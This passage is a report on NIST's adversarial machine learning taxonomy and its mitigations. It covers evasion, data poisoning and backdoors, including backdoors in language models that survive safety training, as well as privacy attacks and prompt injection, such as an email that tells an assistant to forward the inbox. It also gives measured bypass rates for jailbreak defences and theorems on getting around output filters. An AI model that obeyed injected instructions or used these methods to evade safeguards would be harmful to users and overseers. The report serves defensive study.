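# NIST's adversarial machine learning taxonomy and the EU's plan to standardise AI cybersecurity

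## What the NIST taxonomy is and what legal force it has

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning systems, and of defences against these attacks. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce that develops measurement methods and technical standards, publishes a taxonomy of these attacks. The taxonomy also covers mitigations, NIST's word for measures that reduce the chance or the harm of an attack. NIST warns that many of them lack any proof that they work. The European Union is writing a standard on largely the same attacks, to support a binding duty in its AI Act.

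Suppose a car's camera uses a model trained on labelled photographs to tell stop signs from speed limit signs. Someone puts a few stickers on a stop sign. People still see a stop sign, but the model reads a speed limit and the car drives on. The attacker has exploited the way the model generalises from its data, without breaking into the car's computer. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the latest final edition of the taxonomy, lists misread stop signs among the well-known cases, along with altered images that made autonomous vehicles swerve into the oncoming lane.

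### The classes of attack

The sticker trick is an evasion attack, in which someone alters an input at the time of use so that a trained model gives a wrong output. The altered input is called an adversarial example. If $f$ is the model and $x$ the original input, the attacker looks for an $x'$ close to $x$ by some measure of distance but with $f(x') \neq f(x)$, often aiming for a particular wrong answer. Images suit this attack well because pixel values vary continuously, so the attacker can follow the model's gradients (the directions in which small changes move its output fastest).

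A poisoning attack usually comes earlier. The attacker tampers with training data, or with the model itself, so that the trained model misbehaves. The first ones date from 2006, against software that learned to recognise computer worms, and 2008, against spam filters. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish several kinds:

- Availability poisoning degrades the model so that its users can no longer rely on it.
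- Targeted poisoning makes the model fail on a few chosen inputs.
- Backdoor poisoning teaches the model to make an error whenever a certain pattern appears in the input.
- Model poisoning changes the model's parameters directly. It is most common in federated learning, where many participants send updates to a shared model, and in supply chains, where a supplier can slip malicious code into a model that others build on.

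In a privacy attack, someone extracts confidential information about the training data or the model from a system. Membership inference reveals whether a given record was in the training set, which could expose a patient's diagnosis if the training set is a hospital's list of patients with one disease. Reconstruction recovers the content of training records, and property inference recovers facts about the training data as a whole. In model extraction, the attacker queries the model to recover information about its design or parameters, or to build a working copy. Traditional cybersecurity would classify all these attacks under "confidentiality", as the EU draft does. NIST keeps "privacy" because researchers in the field tend to use that word for leaks about both the training data and the model. Encrypting the data during training doesn't rule out these attacks, since a deployed model can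 still leak information through its answers.

These classes come from work on predictive AI, which classifies things or estimates numbers. Generative AI, such as the large language models behind chatbots, is also open to prompt injection, in which instructions divert a model from its intended task. The attacker may type them in directly or hide them in material that the model reads. An assistant that summarises email might open a message containing an instruction to forward the whole inbox. Vassilev and colleagues treat direct prompting and indirect prompt injection separately because an indirect attacker never needs to talk to the model.

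The taxonomy excludes attacks on the computers that host a model, which it leaves to existing cybersecurity taxonomies. It also excludes failures that need no attacker, such as inaccuracy. It does not try to be exhaustive, which would be hard in a field that, by the report's count, produced more than 11,000 papers between 2021 and July 2024.

### How the scheme sorts an attack

The 2025 edition classifies each attack by five criteria, including the type of system (predictive or generative) and the stage of the life cycle (training or deployment).

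The taxonomy also classifies attacks by the attacker's goal. An attacker may want to disrupt a predictive system's service (an availability breakdown), make the system produce wrong results that suit the attacker (an integrity violation), or extract information (a privacy compromise). For generative systems there is a fourth goal, misuse, where the attacker gets around the developer's restrictions on harmful uses.

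The fourth thing is capability, meaning what the attacker can control or access. For predictive systems, Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities: control of the training data, the model's parameters, the inputs at the time of use, or the source code; query access to the model; and a "label limit", which is a restriction, since the attacker can insert training examples but cannot choose their labels.

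Finally, the taxonomy classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the model's training data, architecture and settings. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model and uses the same interface as any other user. Gray-box attacks lie in between. Black-box attacks are the most realistic, but white-box attacks matter more for judging a defence because they test it against the worst plausible opponent. White-box attacks also include adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence.

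The stop sign attack fits easily into the taxonomy. The system is predictive, the attack happens at deployment, the goal is an integrity violation, and the attacker controls the input. If the attacker has the model's full details, the attack is evasion, indexed as NISTAML.022 in the 2025 edition. If the attacker can only send the model pictures and see its outputs, it is black-box evasion, NISTAML.025.

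Suppose instead that the attacker had slipped photographs of stop signs with yellow squares on them into the training set, each labelled "speed limit", and later stuck a yellow square on a real sign. The result on the road would look the same, but in the taxonomy this is backdoor poisoning (NISTAML.023), which begins at the training stage and requires control of both the training data and the later input. The two cases call for different precautions, because screening the training data might catch the yellow squares but would do nothing about the stickers in the first case.

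The scheme isn't perfectly regular. One attack can serve several goals, so the index lists prompt injection under all four goals for generative systems, with the same number each time. Supply chain attacks have their own branch, although a supply chain is a route of attack, not a goal. The index also contains at least one mistake. Since June 2025, the publication page for Vassilev and colleagues' report has carried a notice of an error on page x, where the index begins.

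### From the 2019 draft to the 2026 draft

NIST's first version of the taxonomy, the draft *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (October 2019), sorted the field into attacks, defences and consequences. Like every later version, it was meant to give people writing future standards a common language.

The present series began with a draft on 8 March 2023. NIST left it open for comment for more than six months, until 30 September, saying it wanted extensive public feedback, as Mitchell (2023) reported in *NIST closes comment period on draft report addressing 'adversarial machine learning'*. The finished first edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024), is numbered AI 100-2 E2023 but came out in January 2024. Its four authors were Apostol Vassilev of NIST, Alina Oprea of Northeastern University, and Alie Fordyce and Hyrum Anderson, who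 both worked for Cisco by the time of the second edition.

The second edition, AI 100-2 E2025, followed in March 2025. Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute and Maia Hamin of what was then the US AI Safety Institute joined the four authors. British participation gave the work some reach beyond the United States, and Cisco described the partnership as a way to align approaches across regions. NIST named two main changes. The new edition updates and restructures the part on generative AI to reflect how businesses now use it, and it adds the numbered index so that engineers in different companies can be sure they mean the same attack.

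NIST said at the time that it would update the report every year, but the next version took nearly twenty months. NIST released it as a draft, SP 2400-102 E2026, on 9 November 2026, with comments open until 18 December, so the 2025 edition remains the latest final text. NIST's catalogue entry for the draft, filed under Hamin (2026), *Adversarial Machine Learning*, lists Vassilev, Oprea, Fordyce (now at the voice AI company ElevenLabs), Davies and Hamin (now at NIST) as authors. Anderson is no longer listed. The title is unchanged, but the report has moved out of the AI 100-2 series, which NIST now calls "historical".

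The main substantive change is a focus on agents, systems in which a language model takes actions itself, such as browsing the web or running commands on a computer. The 2025 edition's section on agent security was less than a page long. According to NIST (2026), the new draft concentrates on attacks against agentic systems and ways to mitigate them, and has a separate index for them. This seems like the right place to expand, because an agent that obeys a hidden instruction can take a harmful action, whereas a chatbot could only give a bad answer.

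The draft also uses "SI systems" where earlier editions had "AI systems". SI stands for "super intelligence", and NIST changed the term because President Trump signed an executive order on 29 September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. For now, "SI" covers exactly the same systems as "AI" did, because the order borrows the existing definition of AI in federal law, as the lawyer Jennifer Dickey explains in *AI by any other name*. The new term could still mislead readers, because AI developers typically use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, as Giella (2026) points out in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. Agencies need not rewrite older documents, and Giella found in December that some still said "AI". The two terms could later come to mean different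 things, because the order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition of super intelligence.

### What the taxonomy obliges anyone to do

The NIST taxonomy has no legal force by itself. In a footnote near the start of the 2025 edition, Vassilev and colleagues explain that words such as "guide" and "guidance" refer to material for voluntary use and do not have the meaning they would have in a regulation. They add that the document creates no legal standard, legal requirement or defence under any law.

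A company that follows every suggestion in the NIST taxonomy can't use that alone as a defence if an attacker poisons its model anyway and a customer sues. Nor can a customer win merely by showing that the company ignored the taxonomy. A contract or another law could still refer to the document and give it legal force. In the EU, by contrast, following a harmonised standard can create a legal presumption that a product meets the law.

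The taxonomy also makes no recommendation on risk tolerance, the level of risk that an organisation or society should accept, because it depends too much on the application. An error rate that is acceptable in a film recommendation service might be intolerable in a medical device. This reasoning is sound, but it means that a developer can learn from the taxonomy which attacks to consider and what the usual mitigations can't do, but not when the system is secure enough to sell.

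### How NIST turns the taxonomy into controls

NIST leaves the practical instructions to other publications. The work closest to the taxonomy is a project called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, which adapts SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls (safeguards such as access restrictions, event logs and checks on suppliers). An overlay selects the controls that matter for one kind of technology and explains how to apply them. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025) lists the 2025 taxonomy as directly related to the project, and the slides in NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025) show that Vassilev was one of the presenters when the agency introduced the plan to the public.

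The plan covers several situations, including the use of generative AI, the use and fine-tuning of predictive AI, and the use of agents. For developers, NIST (2025) proposes to map the catalogue's controls to its existing advice on secure development and on the misuse of powerful models. NIST published a concept paper on 14 August 2025 and aimed for a first public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began that October. In January 2026 it had an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI and asked for initial feedback by 13 February, ahead of the full public draft. The text is to become part of a series of reports that starts with NIST's IR 8605 and IR 8605A.

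The Cyber AI Profile is more general. It applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a widely used guide to managing an organisation's security risks, to artificial intelligence. NIST issued a preliminary draft, IR 8596, in December 2025 and held a workshop on it on 14 January 2026. Melissa Ruzzi of the security company AppOmni told SiliconANGLE (2025) that the draft had no guidance for systems in which one AI directs another. Ruzzi argued that the AI in such systems sets some of the parameters that NIST expects people to control. NIST has since requested information on how to measure and improve the security of AI agents, according to Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*.

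All of this remains optional for private companies, which NIST says may use "as many – or as few" of the overlays' suggestions as they like. By contrast, the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 requires federal agencies to protect their information systems in line with NIST's mandatory standards. One of those standards, FIPS 200, requires agencies to select controls from SP 800-53. The duty also covers systems that contractors run for an agency, but not national security systems, which have their own rules.

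Agencies start from a baseline, a subset of the catalogue matched to the harm a breach could do, and then tailor it to the system. They would use an AI overlay during this tailoring. So the taxonomy may affect what an agency has to do about a poisoned training set, but only after NIST has translated it into controls and the agency has adopted them. Even then, the agency would have to put the selected controls in place and check that they operate as intended, but would not have to prove that no adversarial example can fool the model.

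## How well defences work against each kind of attack

Few defences come with a proof of that kind, and the existing proofs cover narrow cases. Most other defences are supported only by test results, which researchers have often overturned with a better attack. Vassilev and colleagues assessed each class of defence in the 2025 edition, and NIST did not mention any change to those assessments when it announced the November 2026 draft.

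### Evasion

Defences against adversarial examples have a poor record. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past ten methods for detecting them. A year later, the Obfuscated Gradients attack used approximate gradients to beat several defences that hid the model's real ones. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues circumvented 13 published defences with adaptive attacks. Vassilev and colleagues see a pattern in which researchers test their defences against weak attackers, and stronger attackers then break them. Better detectors are unlikely to solve the problem, because Tramèr has also shown that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as classifying them correctly.

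Three kinds of defence have held up better: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification.

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model while training it. For each training example, an algorithm searches for the small change that does the most damage, and the model then learns the correct label for the changed version:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le r} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y) \right]$$

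Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $L$ for the loss (a measure of error) and $r$ for the largest change the developer wants the model to withstand. Using a stronger attack in the inner search makes the model more resilient. But repeating the search throughout training takes a lot of computation, and the model usually becomes less accurate on ordinary inputs. The method also does not prove that the model is resilient, because the search may miss the worst change. A model trained on faint pixel noise may still fail on stickers.

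Randomised smoothing does give a provable guarantee. The system classifies many copies of an image, each with its own random noise, and returns the most common answer. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, the model gives the top answer on a share $p_A$ of the copies, and no other answer has a share above $p_B$. Now an attacker moves the image by a distance $r$, where distance means the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values (the $\ell_2$ norm). Whatever the model looks like inside, the top answer's share can't fall below $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - r/\sigma)$, and no other share can rise above $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + r/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. These two limits meet when $r$ equals

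$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

so no change smaller than $R$ can alter the answer.

With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, $R$ is about 0.64, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a change of this size spread evenly across the image moves each value by only $0.64/\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 0.0017$, which is under half of one brightness step in 255. If the change is confined to a sticker covering 20 × 20 pixels, the guarantee covers a change of about five steps in each value there. A visible sticker would change many of those values by far more, so the guarantee wouldn't cover the stop sign attack.

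Adding more noise doesn't always enlarge the radius, because it also makes the images harder to classify and so lowers $p_A$. The system estimates the shares from a sample of noisy copies, so each answer takes many runs of the model and the guarantee holds only with high probability. Vassilev and colleagues add that smoothing typically certifies only some of the test inputs. Its big advantage is that it scales to classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs.

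Formal verification aims to prove that a network gives the same label to every input in some region, such as all images within a certain distance of the original. Reluplex, an early tool, uses a solver for logical and arithmetic constraints, which works for small networks. AI2, the first tool to handle the convolutional networks common in image recognition, tracks a simplified outer boundary of the region through each layer. This takes less computation, but the boundary is looser than the true one, so AI2 can fail to verify a robust network. Later tools can handle larger networks, though Vassilev and colleagues still list scale, heavy computation and the restricted range of supported operations as limits. They also note that avionics and cryptography have used formal methods for many years, but mainly where regulation requires it.

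All three defences trade accuracy for robustness. This may be because models rely on patterns that predict the label well but that people don't perceive. An attacker can change these patterns without anyone noticing, but a model that learns to ignore them loses useful information. Making a model more robust can also make it less fair. A developer can discard any model that another model beats on one measure and at least matches on the rest. The remaining models form a Pareto front, and the choice among them depends on what the system is for.

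The attacks that a proof covers may also differ from those used in practice. Apruzzese and colleagues, whose work the taxonomy cites, examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain, and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring images, rather than mathematical optimisation. Such changes can easily exceed a radius of 0.64.

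### Poisoning

Data sanitisation removes suspicious examples before training. One early method drops an example if adding it makes the model less accurate. Other methods look for outliers, or for clusters in a model's internal representations of the data. Availability poisoning is the easiest kind to notice because it noticeably lowers ordinary accuracy figures, but by then the developer has already paid for the training.

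A backdoor can leave a model's ordinary accuracy almost unchanged. Vassilev and colleagues say that sanitisation works better when the attacker controls a relatively large share of the data. In the example of the yellow squares on stop signs, thousands of mislabelled photographs might form an obvious cluster, but a few dozen might not. Well-known defences can also fail outside image recognition. Severi and colleagues found that two did not work on malware classifiers when the attacker left the labels correct.

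NIST is more pessimistic about targeted poisoning, which it calls "notoriously challenging to defend against". It suggests conventional security measures, such as access controls and records of where the data came from. Differential privacy can also help by limiting the influence of any single example, again with some loss of accuracy.

Trigger reconstruction looks for backdoors in a model that has already been trained. NeuralCleanse, for example, searches for a pattern that reliably pushes test images into one class. If a small yellow square makes the model classify every sign as a speed limit sign, the developer has probably found a backdoor and can try to remove it by pruning or retraining the network. The method generally relies on the trigger looking the same each time and staying in a fixed place. Attackers have since built triggers that move around the image, change with its content,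 or look like natural reflections.

A learning algorithm treats a yellow square that predicts "speed limit" like any other useful feature. Khaddaj and colleagues showed that a defender cannot distinguish backdoors from natural features without assuming something about the attack. They assumed that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data, which gave them a detection method with theoretical guarantees. Those guarantees would not cover a weaker backdoor.

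Certified ensembles need no assumption about what the trigger looks like. Deep Partition Aggregation, for example, splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each part and takes a majority vote. Each example that an attacker inserts lands in one part, so it can switch at most one vote. Suppose 35 of 50 models vote "stop sign" and 15 vote "speed limit". Nine poisoned examples could reduce the result to 26 against 24 but couldn't overturn it, while ten could force a tie. The drawbacks are that the vote margin limits how many inserted examples the guarantee covers, and that each model trains on only a fiftieth of the data.

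Researchers designed most of these mitigations for convolutional image classifiers and backdoors with a fixed pattern. These classifiers are small enough for a defender to train many times. One method of detecting backdoored models has to learn from thousands of models, which is impractical for large language models. Certified defences are also hard to scale to models of that size.

Developers of generative models have weaker defences. An attacker can buy a web domain that a public training set links to and replace the content there. If the dataset's publisher provides cryptographic hashes, anyone who downloads the data can detect the replacement, but not content that was malicious from the start. Such content is hard to filter out of a corpus of trillions of words. Backdoors in a model from an outside supplier can survive fine-tuning and further safety training, so Vassilev and colleagues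 recommend treating such a model as an untrusted component and limiting the harm its outputs can do.

In federated learning, the server can try to exclude malicious updates before combining the rest. Attackers can evade this filtering by adding a constraint to their own optimisation that makes the harmful update resemble an honest one.

### Privacy attacks and model extraction

Differential privacy is the strongest defence in the taxonomy, but it protects only some things. A training procedure $M$ has this property, with privacy parameter $\varepsilon$, if for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $S$ of possible outputs,

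$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

A common variant adds a second parameter, $\delta$, which allows a small probability of accidental leakage. To train a model this way, developers usually limit how far each example can move the model's parameters and then add random noise.

Differential privacy limits membership inference. Suppose an attacker uses the output of a hospital's model to guess whether a patient was in the training set. The chance of correctly flagging a member is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the chance of wrongly flagging a non-member. If $\varepsilon = 1$ and the attacker accepts a 1% false alarm rate, the attack can catch at most 2.7% of members. The output can also multiply the attacker's odds that a patient was a member by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, so with $\varepsilon = 1$, an attacker who starts at 50% can reach at most 73%. These limits hold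 for every attack, including future ones.

But the guarantee is strong only when $\varepsilon$ is small, and a small $\varepsilon$ requires so much noise that the results become less useful. Vassilev and colleagues note that organisations often choose large values in practice, and cite $\varepsilon = 19.61$ for the 2020 US census release. At that value, the formal bound alone rules out almost nothing. Since $e^{19.61}$ is about 330 million, the bound would allow an attacker to go from odds of one in a million to about 330 to 1 in favour.

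The bound describes the worst case, and the mathematical analysis is often loose, so real attackers may learn far less than it allows. It therefore doesn't show that the census exposed anyone. Because nobody can determine the actual protection from the value of $\varepsilon$, NIST recommends privacy auditing, in which a tester inserts artificial records into the training data and measures how well an attack can detect them. An audit establishes only a minimum level of leakage, since a better attack might reveal more.

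Differential privacy also does nothing to stop model extraction. It limits how much the output depends on any one training record, but someone copying the model wants its overall behaviour, which should be much the same with or without that record. Property inference, which seeks facts about the training set as a whole, is hard to prevent for a similar reason, and several attempts to do so with differential privacy have failed.

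Against model extraction, providers can limit the number of queries, look for suspicious ones, or harden the hardware against attacks that infer details of a model from physical signals such as electromagnetic emissions. Vassilev and colleagues warn that "motivated and well-resourced attackers" can circumvent these measures. An attacker could, for instance, spread queries over many accounts or choose them so that fewer are needed. Carlini and colleagues recovered an entire layer of some commercial language models (up to mathematical symmetries) through query access alone, although a perfect copy may be out of reach. Query limits still make extraction harder, and they may also hinder black-box evasion, although recent evasion methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

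### Prompt injection

A language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text, so it can't reliably tell a user's request from a command inside an email it is summarising. Developers have tried training models to prioritise some sources, marking untrusted text, rewording inputs and running separate detectors. Vassilev and colleagues conclude that current models remain highly vulnerable to direct prompt injection and that no mitigation fully protects against the indirect kind.

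The main advice is to design systems on the assumption that attacks may succeed. An email assistant could use one model to read messages and another, which never sees the raw messages, to send email. A hidden instruction to forward the inbox might still manipulate the reading model, but that model couldn't forward anything. It could still produce a false summary, so this design limits the harm without removing the weakness.

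Later measurements mostly support this advice. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts by which users get round a model's restrictions). Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Under adaptive attack, the rates were very different:

| Type of defence | Defences tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
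|---|---|---|
| Added or reworded instructions | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90%, but 71% for PIGuard |
| Check based on a secret | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel: bypassed in every case; MELON: 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

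Results for the defence MetaSecAlign show how misleading a fixed test can be. The reported success rate of attacks against it was 2% on a standard set, but 96% once the attackers adapted. On a selected subset of the tests, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants in a red-teaming competition (an organised attempt to break the defences) collectively succeeded every time.

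Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much effort it would take. These figures therefore don't mean that a casual attacker would succeed nine times out of ten. The researchers still consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

Defences that restrict what the whole system can do have produced more encouraging results. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten defences against adaptive attacks and found that some still gave protection, especially those at the system level. Five of the ten had kept the success rate of fixed attacks close to zero on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model. Adaptive attacks succeeded more often against four of these five. The exception was Progent, which enforces a policy outside the model that does the work. Progent's developers report attack success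 of roughly 0.5% to 4.2% under their own adaptive attacks, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026). An obvious weak point is that Progent can use a language model to write the policy, and an attacker may be able to influence that model.

There is less evidence on agents that browse the web. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) describes adaptive testing of their defences as still limited in scope. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) concludes that prompt injection "is not solved". In one of its comparisons, an adaptive attack succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios with only 25 queries to the model, while an existing attack succeeded in 2. Even a 7.5% success rate would be serious for an agent that reads hundreds of untrusted pages a day. NIST (2026) has argued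 for monitoring and updating AI systems continuously, which makes sense here because a defence that works against current attacks can fail against a new one.

### Why the results are hard to compare

Six successes in 80 is far below the rates above 90% from 2025, but the two figures can't be used to judge whether defences have improved. Nasr and colleagues used the same 80 scenarios with different attacks and query budgets. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* reports that comparison with earlier adaptive attacks is generally difficult because reproducible implementations are lacking. Nasr and colleagues also warn against comparing defences within their own results, because they mostly followed the test procedure from each defence's original paper. PIGuard's 71% therefore doesn't necessarily make it a better defence than one with 95%.

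Vassilev and colleagues argue that, for both evasion and poisoning, the lack of reliable benchmarks makes results from different papers "routinely incomparable", because the papers rely on different assumptions and methods. They call for standard benchmarks, and for researchers to try to break their own defences before publishing them.

A standard benchmark would have to include adaptive attacks, because developers could tune their defences to a fixed list. The near-zero attack success rates that Nasr and colleagues overturned came largely from tests using fixed lists. *AutoDojo* is an attempt to make adaptive testing easier to run. Even if a defence passes a good test, a stronger attack could still break it.

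NIST also wants researchers to measure accuracy, robustness and other properties together, which makes testing more expensive and can make it unclear which of two defences is better.

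## What mathematics rules out and what it leaves possible

Since adaptive attacks have broken so many defences, it is natural to ask whether a secure one is possible at all. People often run together three different claims about this:

- Nobody has yet proved that a given defence works.
- Nobody ever could prove that a defence stops every attack, because some attack will always get through.
- Defences are useless.

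Vassilev and colleagues say that most mitigations lack proofs. They cite several theorems suggesting that some attacks will always get through, and write that full robustness may be mathematically impossible "without additional assumptions". But they argue that attacking a model before its release can close off many routes for attackers, and that this can make an attack take more resources than they have.

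### The comparison with cryptography

Vassilev and colleagues say that modern cryptography often relies on algorithms that are secure "in an information-theoretic sense", meaning that a formal proof establishes their security under certain conditions. They contrast these with the widely used machine learning algorithms, which have no such proofs.

This wording overstates the security of cryptography. Information-theoretic security usually means that even an attacker with unlimited computing power would learn nothing. The one-time pad achieves this by combining each message with a random key that is as long as the message and never reused. Most everyday encryption is less secure. Public-key encryption typically relies on the unproven assumption that some mathematical problem, such as factoring very large numbers, is too hard for any realistic attacker.

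So the difference is one of degree, though it is large. Cryptographers can define exactly what counts as breaking a scheme. They can then often show that anyone who broke it could also solve a hard mathematical problem, so the scheme's security rests on one well-studied assumption, that the problem is hard. The developer of a stop sign classifier has no exact definition of "still looks like a stop sign to a person". Randomised smoothing and differential privacy come closer to cryptography because they replace such vague goals with exact ones, but their guarantees hold only within limits.

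### Detection and hidden features

One theorem that Vassilev and colleagues cite comes from Tramèr's *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021). A detector here is a classifier that can also reject an input. It is robust for an image if it labels the original correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every altered version within distance $\epsilon$. Tramèr proved that anyone with such a detector could build a classifier that is robust up to $\epsilon/2$ without the option to reject.

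Suppose the classifier receives an altered image $x'$ within $\epsilon/2$ of the original $x$. If the detector accepts $x'$, the classifier uses the detector's label. If not, the classifier searches all images within $\epsilon/2$ of $x'$ for one that the detector accepts. At least one exists, because $x$ itself is in range. Any image it finds is within $\epsilon/2 + \epsilon/2 = \epsilon$ of $x$, so the detector must have labelled it correctly. A similar argument turns a classifier that is robust up to $\epsilon/2$ into a detector that is robust up to $\epsilon$.

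The theorem doesn't show that robust detection is impossible. It also leaves open whether detection takes less computation than classification, because the search would be far too slow in practice. It is most useful for checking whether a detector's claimed robustness is plausible. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, a detector with 90% robust accuracy against changes of 8/255 per pixel value would imply a classifier with 90% robust accuracy against changes of 4/255. The best classifier at the time reached about 79%. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors and found that 12 implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed.

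Fang and colleagues, whom the taxonomy also cites, do prove an impossibility result about detecting inputs unlike the training data. It applies when the unfamiliar data overlap with the familiar data.

Backdoors raise a similar problem. Khaddaj and colleagues found that a defender can't tell backdoors from natural features without further assumptions. Suppose one town puts yellow squares on its speed limit signs, and an honest photographer takes pictures of them. An attacker could submit the same pictures, correctly labelled, and later stick a yellow square on a stop sign. An algorithm that sees only the data has to treat the two cases alike, so the defender needs outside information, such as who supplied the pictures, or an assumption about how strong the backdoor is.

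Inspecting the finished model may not help either. Vassilev and colleagues cite work by Goldwasser and colleagues describing undetectable Trojans (hidden malicious functions) that someone could plant in a model. It is not yet clear whether these Trojans are practical.

### Filtering what a model writes

For language models, the taxonomy cites *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023), which examines filters that judge a model's output by its meaning. Part of the paper's argument uses Rice's theorem, which states that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. So no filter can correctly sort every program that a chatbot might write into harmful and harmless. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited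 memory. The theorem also allows a cautious filter that blocks every program it can't show to be safe, along with many harmless ones.

Their main theorem does cover outputs of limited length. Suppose a user asks a model to write a forbidden recipe in a cipher, and the filter has no information about which ciphers the user can decode. A filter that classifies text by meaning has to treat the enciphered recipe as forbidden too. But for any innocent text, some cipher turns a forbidden text into exactly that text. The filter therefore has to block everything or allow everything.

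The theorem assumes that the model can carry out any such transformation and that the user might be able to reverse it. This worst case seems rather artificial insofar as it relies on custom ciphers. An attacker who could specify a cipher that turns a particular bomb recipe into a particular cake recipe would more or less have the bomb recipe already. Glukhov and colleagues accept that real attackers would need a general-purpose cipher. Its output would usually look like gibberish, which a filter could reject, although an attacker might find a way to disguise it as prose.

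Another attack in the same paper needs no cipher. A user asks for the components of a ransomware program in separate conversations, where each looks harmless, and then assembles them. Limiting a system to pre-approved answers would prevent unexpected outputs but make it much less useful. Glukhov and colleagues instead recommend access controls and user monitoring, as in other areas of computer security.

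### Triggering rare behaviour

Vassilev and colleagues also report that if a model has any probability of showing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt can trigger it. This result comes from *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023), but the theorem in that paper needs stronger assumptions than this summary suggests.

Wolf and colleagues treat a model's output distribution as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

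$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight of the bad part before anyone enters a prompt. The attacker writes a prompt in the style of $P_-$. Each sentence is more likely under $P_-$ than under $P_+$, by a factor of at least $e^{\beta}$ on a suitable average, so the weight of the bad part grows roughly like $\alpha e^{\beta n}$ after $n$ sentences. Even a tiny $\alpha$ can't hold out for long against exponential growth. If behaviour scores run from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and the bad part always scores $\gamma$ or lower on average, then a prompt of

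$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + \ln\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \ln 4\right)$$

sentences is enough to bring the whole model's average score below $\gamma + \epsilon$.

For Meta's LLaMA models, Wolf and colleagues estimated that $\ln(1/\alpha)$ was between 18 and 30 and $\beta$ between 5 and 20. With these values and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the prompt would need at most about seven sentences. Making the bad part a million times rarer would add fewer than three sentences, and generating 100 answers and choosing the best-behaved one would add less than one.

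The theorem depends on the assumption that the bad component stays bad whatever the prompt. A language model gives almost any sentence some tiny probability, but it may not contain a distinct component that would keep producing bad ones. Wolf and colleagues couldn't extract the real components from a model, so they substituted models fine-tuned to behave badly. Prompts from one of these substitutes made a version of Llama 2 behave disagreeably after about three sentences, which fits the theory. The theorem covers only the model itself, with its parameters fixed. It doesn't rule out protecting the model with a separate filter, a limit on prompt length, or methods that adjust its internal activity while it runs.

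### NIST's proof from Gödel's theorem

Vassilev, the taxonomy's lead author, has since tried to prove something more general. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) extends Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem to the guardrails around AI systems. Gödel showed that any consistent, finite set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. *IEEE Security & Privacy* published Vassilev's article (2026) on 14 May 2026, and on 9 June NIST announced it as a proof that there will always be a way to make an AI system disregard its rules.

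In the preprint, a policy $\Pi$ forbids certain prompts, which form the set $\Gamma_\Pi$. A checker $C_\Pi(T, p)$ returns 1 if the statement $T$ is true and $p$ is a proof of it that the checker can verify. The theorem states that for any checker there is a true statement $T_\Pi$ such that

$$C_\Pi(T_\Pi, p) \neq 1 \quad \text{for all } p$$

It assumes prompts of unlimited length and unlimited computing power. The proof follows a version of Gödel's theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974:

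1. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because an attacker can always lengthen one by adding harmless text, such as a remark about the weather.
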